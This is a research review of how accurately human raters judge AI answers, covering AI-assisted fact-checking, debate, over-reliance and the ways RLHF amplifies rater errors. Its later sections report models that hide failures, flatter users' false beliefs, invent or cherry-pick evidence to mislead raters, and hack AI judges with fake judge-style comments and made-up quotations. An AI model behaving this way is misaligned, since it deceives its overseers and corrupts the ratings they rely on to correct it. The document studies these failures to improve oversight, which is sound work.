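A rating page should offer both "maybe", for raters who find two answers reasonable, and "I can't tell from what I see", for raters who lack evidence. Raters who lack evidence need access to more of it, while those who find two answers reasonable may need a clearer definition, or nothing at all. Merging options loses this information. The public Civil Comments toxicity ratings, for example, don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say". When Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, their estimates of how many comments were toxic depended on what they assumed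 about the raters in that combined group.

The option helps only if raters recognize when they don't know the answer. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers would probably have seen no reason to use it. Other raters may use it to avoid work, which a researcher can detect by including some answers that raters can clearly judge from the page.

The effect of a "cannot tell" option also depends on how developers treat those answers. In the CUDA example, an honest rater would choose it for every empty log. If developers count these runs as zero, the agent that suppresses errors appears to be worth (10 + 0)/2, or 5 points, which is more than the 4 it got from the trusting rater. If they discard the runs, only its successes remain, and it appears to be worth 10. The agent that installs normally stays at 2.5 either way. If every "cannot tell" leads to a full inspection,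 the rater sees the hidden failures and the first agent's apparent value drops to its true value of 1, so suppressing errors no longer gives it an advantage.

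## Which part AI assistance and debate improve

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right could ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant might find a source that settles the question, point out a mistake the rater missed, or just give its own verdict.

In the lens model, a new source adds evidence, which can raise task predictability, R_e. Pointing out a mistake the rater could already have seen can improve knowledge, G, without adding evidence, by leading the rater to give the mistake the weight it deserves. The AI's verdict is a new cue, which raises the highest accuracy the rater can reach if it carries information the other cues lack, but the rater has to decide how far to trust it.

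Trusting an AI verdict too much can make a rater less accurate than having no verdict. Suppose a perfectly consistent rater correctly gives support three times as much weight as polish, and has an accuracy of 0.632. Adding an AI verdict with a validity of 0.2, unrelated to the other two cues, raises the highest possible accuracy to √(0.40 + 0.04), or 0.663. To reach it, the rater must give the verdict a third of the weight of support. If the rater instead gives the verdict twice the weight of support, knowledge drops from 1 to 0.71 and accuracy to 0.47.

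Researchers who test AI assistance usually measure how often people are right, without estimating any term of the equation. Assigning their results to R_e, G or R_s is therefore an interpretation, and often more than one assignment fits.

### Early critique tools

Some of the first experiments gave people AI-written critiques. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries in 2022, and CriticGPT followed in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the critiques helped people find flaws in both cases, but that critics can also invent problems.

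A correct critique mainly directs the rater's attention to a flaw that was already in the text. An invented flaw is a cue with no validity, and a rater who believes it will mark down a good answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that holds in general, there is little reason to keep the human rater.

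### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues looked for conditions in which people do add something. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The gold label was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

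The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowdworkers who checked them with web access but without the AI's help were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several crowdworkers raised this to 80.6%, or to 84.7% according to the paper's appendix, both below the AI's accuracy.

The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting 60.5% right against 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. Sending these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This routing works because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it would fail and people didn't fail on all the same sentences. It doesn't improve anyone's judgment. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to test it, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

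They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the hard sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences under different conditions. One group worked unaided. The others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or a simple debate made of two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows three of the ten conditions.

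| What the raters saw | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how often the AI was right:

overall = 0.605 · (correct where the AI was right) + 0.395 · (correct where it was wrong)

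The 45% comes from solving this equation for the missing number. The paper gives two different figures for unaided raters, 69.3% in a caption and 67.3% in the appendix. Averaging the two split figures for unaided raters with the same equation gives 67.4%, so the appendix is probably right.

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, by about 15 points, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI, meaning they followed it where it was wrong and they would have done better alone, despite several warnings on the page that its output could be misleading.

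With gains and losses of this size, showing the full output helps overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. On these sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, so the net gain was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The same display might help raters far more on easy sentences, where the AI doesn't need their help.

Neither the debate (64.9% overall accuracy) nor the search results without selected quotes (68.7%) made a clear difference. The debate was twice as long as any other display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it. They also had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

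The quotes put more evidence on the page, but they may not have raised task predictability, because the unaided raters could search the web too. If the cue list includes everything a rater could find online, the quotes added nothing to it and the ceiling on accuracy stayed the same. Raters would then have improved by finding the relevant passages more often, which would count as better knowledge or better consistency. A researcher would need a record of the pages that unaided raters opened to tell which.

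The harm from the full output is easier to explain, because it is consistent with raters giving too much weight to a cue that was barely better than a coin toss on these sentences. But the verdict wasn't solely responsible. People who saw only a verdict did not do significantly worse where the AI was wrong, while those who also saw a confidence score did.

### Voting, practice and bonuses

Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotes with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. On the 280 hard sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Combining these majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. That is about 69 more correct verdicts out of 1,918.

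The quotes may not explain all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because this run was open to people who had taken part before. In a later wave with more practised raters, routing the hard sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. Individually, unaided raters now got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, compared with 67.3% earlier, and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

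It isn't clear what practice changed. On the full set of sentences, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the later majority vote was right 85.8% of the time. If the earlier majority vote was right 84.7% of the time, as the appendix states, then practice barely improved the vote and mostly reduced random lapses, which voting had already cancelled out. If the earlier figure was 80.6%, raters also made fewer shared mistakes, which suggests better knowledge. The later wave also had fewer ratings per sentence, so the two votes aren't directly comparable. Having the same people rate some sentences twice in each wave would have given a clearer answer.

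Paying raters for accuracy made less difference than practice. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly, and those who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still followed it when it was wrong. Unaided raters offered a bonus did better than those without one on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), so a few may have tried harder on difficult cases, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

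A newer and broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit from combining people with AI. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight datasets. People and models made different mistakes, so combining their judgments could have improved accuracy. But on average, the methods tried did little better than whichever of the two was better alone. With AI assistance, people also corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. Overall accuracy scores hide this problem, so it is useful to split the results by whether the AI was right.

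### Who misses the AI's errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 annotators to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each annotator saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control the errors. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

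About 1,200 of the annotators had answered questions about their attitude to AI, most of them a week earlier. Those who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. A rater's general trust in AI may therefore affect how much weight they give its verdict. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of all the annotators and all right for the other half, but this had no clear effect on how they treated the next seven.

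Some annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct suggestions. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression with controls. The extra work seems to have made people require more evidence before objecting, without changing how well they could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect.

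Annotators caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped figure and 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts as an emission figure. These rules were at the bottom of every page, so many annotators either didn't read them or couldn't apply them, which suggests poor knowledge.

Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to over-reliance. Some people would have misread the same tables without any suggestion.

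### Consulting an AI on unfamiliar subjects

Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the AI knows more than the person checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, simulated this with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They guessed, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

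Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The chatbot was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. On average they gave its answers too little weight, but on the questions it got wrong they gave them too much. No fixed weight could have solved both problems, so they needed some sign of when the chatbot was wrong.

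Half of the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit. An unplanned comparison did show that the arguments helped on questions the chatbot got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations after which people chose the right answer even though the chatbot's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Contradictions are a useful cue, but a consistently wrong model won't produce them.

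The second study gave people more time and better evidence. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same subjects. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

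The lists were meant to redirect attention, but they didn't improve accuracy. People with a list were right 73% of the time, and those without one were right 74% of the time. One reason may be the low quality of the lists, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of the AI's claims are correct may trust its conclusion more, even if the fourth is wrong. The AI's verdict is then a cue that also changes how much weight people give to everything they read afterwards, an effect that a regression that only adds up cues would miss.

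Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If all ten had a true accuracy of 73%, the chance of two scores this high would be about 1%. Unless these two already knew the subjects well, the web contained enough evidence to answer most of the questions correctly, so missing evidence can't explain most of the other people's errors.

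The 106 people had similar scores, as one would expect if most of them followed the same GPT-4 answers on most questions. Averaging their judgments would do little to correct the mistakes they had all taken from GPT-4.

### A more optimistic result from 2022

Bowman and colleagues had reported better results in 2022. In their experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. The questions tested either factual knowledge or comprehension of a long text.

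Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people sent more messages before wrong answers than before right ones (an average of 5.6 against 4.5). A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers. The researchers suggest that people instead answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

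This simple strategy can work well. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and copies the model on the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds. Together they get 30% + 0.75·70%, or 82.5%, right. But if the model's correct answers include every question the person can answer, they get only 75%. The benefit comes from combining two sources of evidence rather than from assessing the model's claims better, and it shrinks as models' knowledge grows, which it has done considerably since 2022.

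The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have asked more about the questions they found hardest, and gotten more of those wrong because they were hard. On the comprehension questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so the explanation doesn't cover that half of the results.

### Debate and hidden source texts

In a debate, the two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so the judge can't defer to the AI and has to consider the arguments.

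*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Many used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In this set-up, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with two human debaters than with a single human adviser, but that debate had no significant advantage when AI models took these roles. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found that debate without a hidden text didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

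The hidden text makes it hard to tell which part of the equation improved. A judge who hasn't read the story has almost no evidence, so task predictability starts out very low. Every passage the debaters quote raises it, so a judge could do better without getting any better at weighing arguments. The result might not carry over to someone reviewing a long piece of code, who can see all of it but has to work out which line matters.

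*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, discussed it over three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and then judged it again. The debaters and the adviser could cite reference sources, so the discussion could add evidence as well as arguments.

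Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. Rahman and colleagues also report that final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after a session with the adviser. This correlation is close to r_a.

The adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so its verdict was no guide to the right answer. People still relied on it heavily. The results below pool the paper's figures by whether the adviser was right.

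| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

This was a hard test for the adviser, because a real AI model chooses its own side and is usually right more than half the time. If people reacted to such a model in the same way, they would judge 84% of claims correctly when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would exceed the 70% for debate once the model was right about 70% of the time. This calculation is rough, since a model may argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it chose itself. But it shows that debate's advantage over an adviser depends heavily on how reliable the adviser is. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that picked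 its own answer.

### Starting beliefs

Raters also take cues from their existing beliefs, not only from the answer. Carro and colleagues studied these beliefs with questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they recruited roughly equal numbers of people with a true general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and people with the opposite, false belief. The participants then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and chose again after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. Each participant did this only once.

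In the debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the adviser group of 80, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debaters had no hidden text, but they were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which can provide far more information on these topics than most people can. Their arguments could therefore still give participants facts they lacked and were not allowed to look up.

In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. Random guessing doesn't explain this improvement. The group started below 50%, so guessing would also have raised its accuracy on average, but it would have made about 19 of those 38 people switch to the wrong answer. With the adviser, 16 people switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

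The comparison between the groups is weaker because they started at different levels, and the nine-point gap at the end could be chance in samples this small. People became more confident in both groups. The increase was larger with the adviser, even though the adviser didn't make them more accurate.

Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of people with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%. One interpretation is that the debate made people rely less on a misleading belief. If so, the average gain depends on the share of people who hold such a belief, which the researchers had set at about half. A company whose raters mostly start with true beliefs should expect a gain closer to eight points than to the study's average of 16.

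In Rahman and colleagues' study, starting beliefs mattered less for debate. The specific claims didn't follow as directly from people's general views. With debate, people with mainstream views and sceptics both started at just over 60% accuracy and gained about seven points. With the single adviser, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics.

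Carro and colleagues also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting people discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

Even where debate clearly helps, these experiments can't show why. A judge may have learned a new fact, noticed a flaw in an argument, or stopped trusting a false belief. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give one group of judges a plain list of the facts and quotes from a debate, and give another group the full debate. If both groups do equally well, the benefit came from the evidence. If the debate group does better, the arguments helped judges weigh the evidence.

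### Remedies and how to test them

The table applies the same reasoning to the main remedies. The second column is an interpretation in every case.

| Remedy | Part expected to change | What researchers measured | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotes | R_e, or G and R_s if raters could have found the evidence themselves | Percent correct on hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, but not with practised raters (Jain and colleagues) | Record what unaided raters look up, and compare the best accuracy possible with and without the quotes |
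| AI verdict with reasoning | G, for better or worse | Percent correct rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong (Jain and colleagues) | Reverse the verdict on some items, and compare its effect on raters with its validity |
| AI critique | G | People found more flaws, but critics also invented some (Saunders and colleagues; McAleese and colleagues) | Give raters true and invented critiques of answers with known flaws, and count how many of each they accept |
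| List of things to look up | G | No gain in percent correct (Recchia and colleagues) | Have experts write the lists, and record whether raters find the deciding fact |
| Debate | R_e if the debaters supply new facts, G if they expose flaws or weaken a false belief | Percent correct rose from 63.2% to 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) and from 41.3% to 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | Compare the debate with a plain list of its facts, and with an adviser that picks its own side |
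| Sending hard items to people | None, since it only changes who judges what | Percent correct rose from 87.7% to 89.3% (Jain and colleagues) | Choose the confidence threshold on one set of items and test it on another |
| Majority vote | R_s, and G if raters err in different directions | Percent correct rose from 75.1% to at least 80.6% (Jain and colleagues) | Compare the gain with the one that retest agreement predicts |
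| Practice | G or R_s | Unaided percent correct on hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1% (Jain and colleagues) | Measure cue weights and retest agreement before and after |
| Bonus for accuracy | R_s, through greater effort | No clear overall gain (Jain and colleagues; Beck and colleagues) | Compare retest agreement with and without a bonus |
| Briefing on true cue validities | G | G·R_s improved in laboratory tasks (Karelaia and Hogarth) | Compare raters' cue weights with the true validities on new answers |

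## How each kind of error affects a model trained on the ratings

One bad rating does little harm, but a reward model can repeat raters' errors when it scores answers they never saw. The effect on the trained assistant depends on whether raters were inconsistent, weighed the evidence wrongly or lacked evidence they needed.

### The reward model as a copy of its raters

Training a reward model is a large-scale version of bootstrapping, which replaces a judge with a formula that weights the evidence as the judge does but applies those weights consistently. In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, these formulas had an average accuracy (G·R_e) of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges they copied.

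A copy can also be worse than the original, because it loses whatever the judge got right for reasons outside the list of cues. Setting G·R_e equal to r_a in the full equation gives the residual agreement at which judge and copy are equally accurate:

C = G·R_e·√((1 − R_s)/(1 + R_s)) / √(1 − R_e²)

With the working paper's average values for G, R_e and R_s, this break-even point is 0.35, far above the average C of 0.05. For experts, the break-even point is about 0.23 and the average C is 0.17, so copying a typical expert would raise accuracy only from 0.49 to about 0.50.

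A reward model is a neural network that processes the whole answer, so it can pick up curved relationships and cues that no researcher thought to list, and it copies raters more closely than a weighted sum does. But its input is usually only the text. NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could search the internet, and a rater who marked an answer down after finding a contradictory source used evidence that the answer didn't contain. Unless the reward model already encodes the relevant knowledge, it can only treat the low score as noise or link it to something visible, such as a missing citation. A reward model therefore probably loses the most when it copies raters who check facts carefully.

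### Inconsistency mostly costs data

Random lapses make the reward model's weights harder to estimate but don't bias them. If the cues are uncorrelated, the number of ratings needed to estimate a weight to within, say, 10% is proportional to (1 − R_s²)/R_s². A rater with a consistency of 0.671, like the one in the two-cue example, has to supply about five times as many ratings as a rater with a consistency of 0.90.

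*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a similar distinction for debate, between systematic error and random noise in human answers. An oversight method can overcome the noise by sampling enough answers.

Lapses do more damage when their frequency depends on the answer. Suppose raters get tired and guess more often on long answers. Their votes will then show only a small difference between good and bad long answers, and the reward model will learn that small difference. The assistant then loses little reward for an error in a long answer, so training does less to prevent such errors. More ratings from equally tired people won't fix this.

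### Training amplifies shared wrong weights

If most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, and training then pushes the AI toward answers that score higher because of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the lens model, agreement with the user is a cue. When the user is wrong, agreement indicates a bad answer, but raters may still reward it.

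Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF that maximises reward but has a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The probability of each answer after training is then

new probability ∝ old probability · e^(β·r)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, meaning how much the training favours reward over staying close to the original model. The probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

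Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, which here is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
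|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row and fairly weak, so someone who looked only at the votes might dismiss it. The formula also helps explain why random inconsistency is less harmful. If lapses halve all the differences in reward, doubling β gives the same result as before.

Amplification also depends on the original model. A model that agrees with the false belief only 0.1% of the time would still do so less than 1% of the time at a β of 10. The danger is therefore mainly on questions that the original model already answers inconsistently.

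Training doesn't always increase agreement when raters choose agreeing answers more often than corrections. Suppose nine tenths of the model's corrections lose to the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth win 99% of the time. The agreeing answer gets about 54% of the votes, yet corrections have the higher average reward, because a 99% win rate implies a very large difference in reward. Training then favours correction. Under strong optimisation, training can instead favour agreement if a few agreeing answers have rewards high enough to outweigh a good average for corrections.

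The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where the reward models favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

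This confirms the predicted direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that raters caused it. Shapira and colleagues measured reward models' scores, not the judgments of the people who supplied the ratings. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score the wrong one higher for reasons unrelated to what people like.

The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on LMArena, because people tend to prefer answers that share their false beliefs. They did not test this. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would be a simple remedy.

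Shapira and colleagues also derive, but do not test, a correction that deducts points from agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the example, a deduction of 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 20% for any β, but it would not lower agreement below its level before training. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as accepting the premise of a question, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

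### Training rewards what raters assume

When raters can't see all the information they need, they make assumptions about the rest, and the reward model learns those assumptions. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, these assumptions favoured the agent that hid its failures. More ratings would only make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise, because every rater sees the same log.

Something similar can happen when raters could get the evidence but don't. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten engineering and computer science students to judge whether programs written by an AI model were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, in effect assuming that a program that handles easy cases also handles hard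 ones.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Passing these tests correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two students' verdicts. The students' accuracy, r_a, which is the correlation between their verdicts and actual correctness, was only 0.49.

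After training, the model wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The experiment shows what happens when training optimises against this way of checking, but it doesn't show that a reward model would have learned to check this way from real votes.

### Training changes what the cues mean

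A program without common errors is normally more likely to be correct. If training removes those errors without making the program correct, their absence becomes a much weaker sign of correctness, and a rater who still relies on it becomes less accurate.

This effect can be large for the two-cue rater, who gives support a weight of 0.3 and polish a weight of 0.6. Suppose the model learns in training to polish any answer, so that polished answers are no more likely than others to be correct. The validity of polish is then 0. If the validity of support is still 0.6, the rater's accuracy is 0.6·0.3 + 0·0.6, or 0.18.

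| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of polish | 0.2 | 0 |
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Knowledge (G) | 0.707 | 0.447 |
| Accuracy (r_a) | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The rater's accuracy falls almost entirely because knowledge falls. The evidence predicts quality almost as well as before, and a rater who relied on support would lose little accuracy. If further training made polished answers worse than plain ones, giving polish a validity of −0.3, the rater's accuracy would be zero.

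Training could also make every answer equally polished. Polish would then no longer mislead the rater about which answer is better, and accuracy would be about 0.23. But if every answer became one standard deviation more polished, the average score would rise by 0.6 standard deviations without any improvement in correctness. A developer who tracked only the ratings would see this as steady progress.

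The reward model has the same problem because it learned the raters' weights when polish was still a useful cue. Developers can collect new ratings during training, but raters whose weights haven't changed will repeat the mistake. To detect the problem, developers need new gold labels for the current model's answers. With about 500 labelled answers before training and 500 after, a drop from 0.30 to 0.18 would exceed twice its standard error.

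Wen and colleagues measured this kind of change with human raters. Besides the programs, they used two-choice questions about long passages. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called.

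| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by raters (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but the reading figure is in percentage points, equal to a relative increase of 59%.

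The first two rows also show that the raters had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more generous. If correctness stayed the same, the extra approvals and extra errors in programming imply that raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more correct ones. With the task-specific reward for reading, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about five fewer correct ones. Greater leniency alone would have increased approval of both kinds.

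On the reading questions, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent but false arguments. Raters had three minutes to check these claims against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people more than ten minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught many of them. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, and experiments from 2026 found the same pattern with much stronger models and AI judges.

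### Training with debate

A method that improves judgment on existing answers may stop working once a model learns to beat it. This matters for debate because its inventors proposed it as a way to train models, but the experiments with human judges in the previous section used debaters that had not been trained against those judges.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in training with an AI judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of human raters. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the judge also read a critic's argument that the solution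 was wrong before deciding, and the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the same as r_a for yes-or-no verdicts, measured the judge's accuracy. The judge did not change during training, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the solutions it was judging. In the baseline, the judge's accuracy fell steadily while the reward rose. The model learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments written to look like the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

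With debate, the judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer. At their best, models trained with debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of a fairly small gap. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when a model has passed its peak and should stop training.

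Some of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. But the debate models eventually plateaued and did not decline as the baseline did, which slower training alone doesn't easily explain.

Debate also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. To encourage honesty, half the prompts the researchers tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned a reward.

 

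With a weaker judge, the critic even made up quotations from the solution. Letting the first debater reply in a third step kept the weaker judge's accuracy more stable.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Requiring short, numbered steps also led to a faster decline. Training on only a fifth of the problems sped up reward hacking too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a shared wrong weight is one of the easiest things for a model to learn from ratings.

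*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with less reassuring results for the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen3-30B. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, but both judges rejected more and more correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in its final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply.

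One likely reason the solutions improved while the judge got worse is that the training compared each solution with others for the same problem. If a judge becomes harsher on all of them equally, the best-scoring solution stays the same, just as a strict rater's severity cancels out when comparing two answers. The type of error also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. That study involved no training, but in three of five pairs of models, debate reduced approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often judges rejected correct ones.

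Wells and colleagues report a single run for each setting and say they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Their debaters could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

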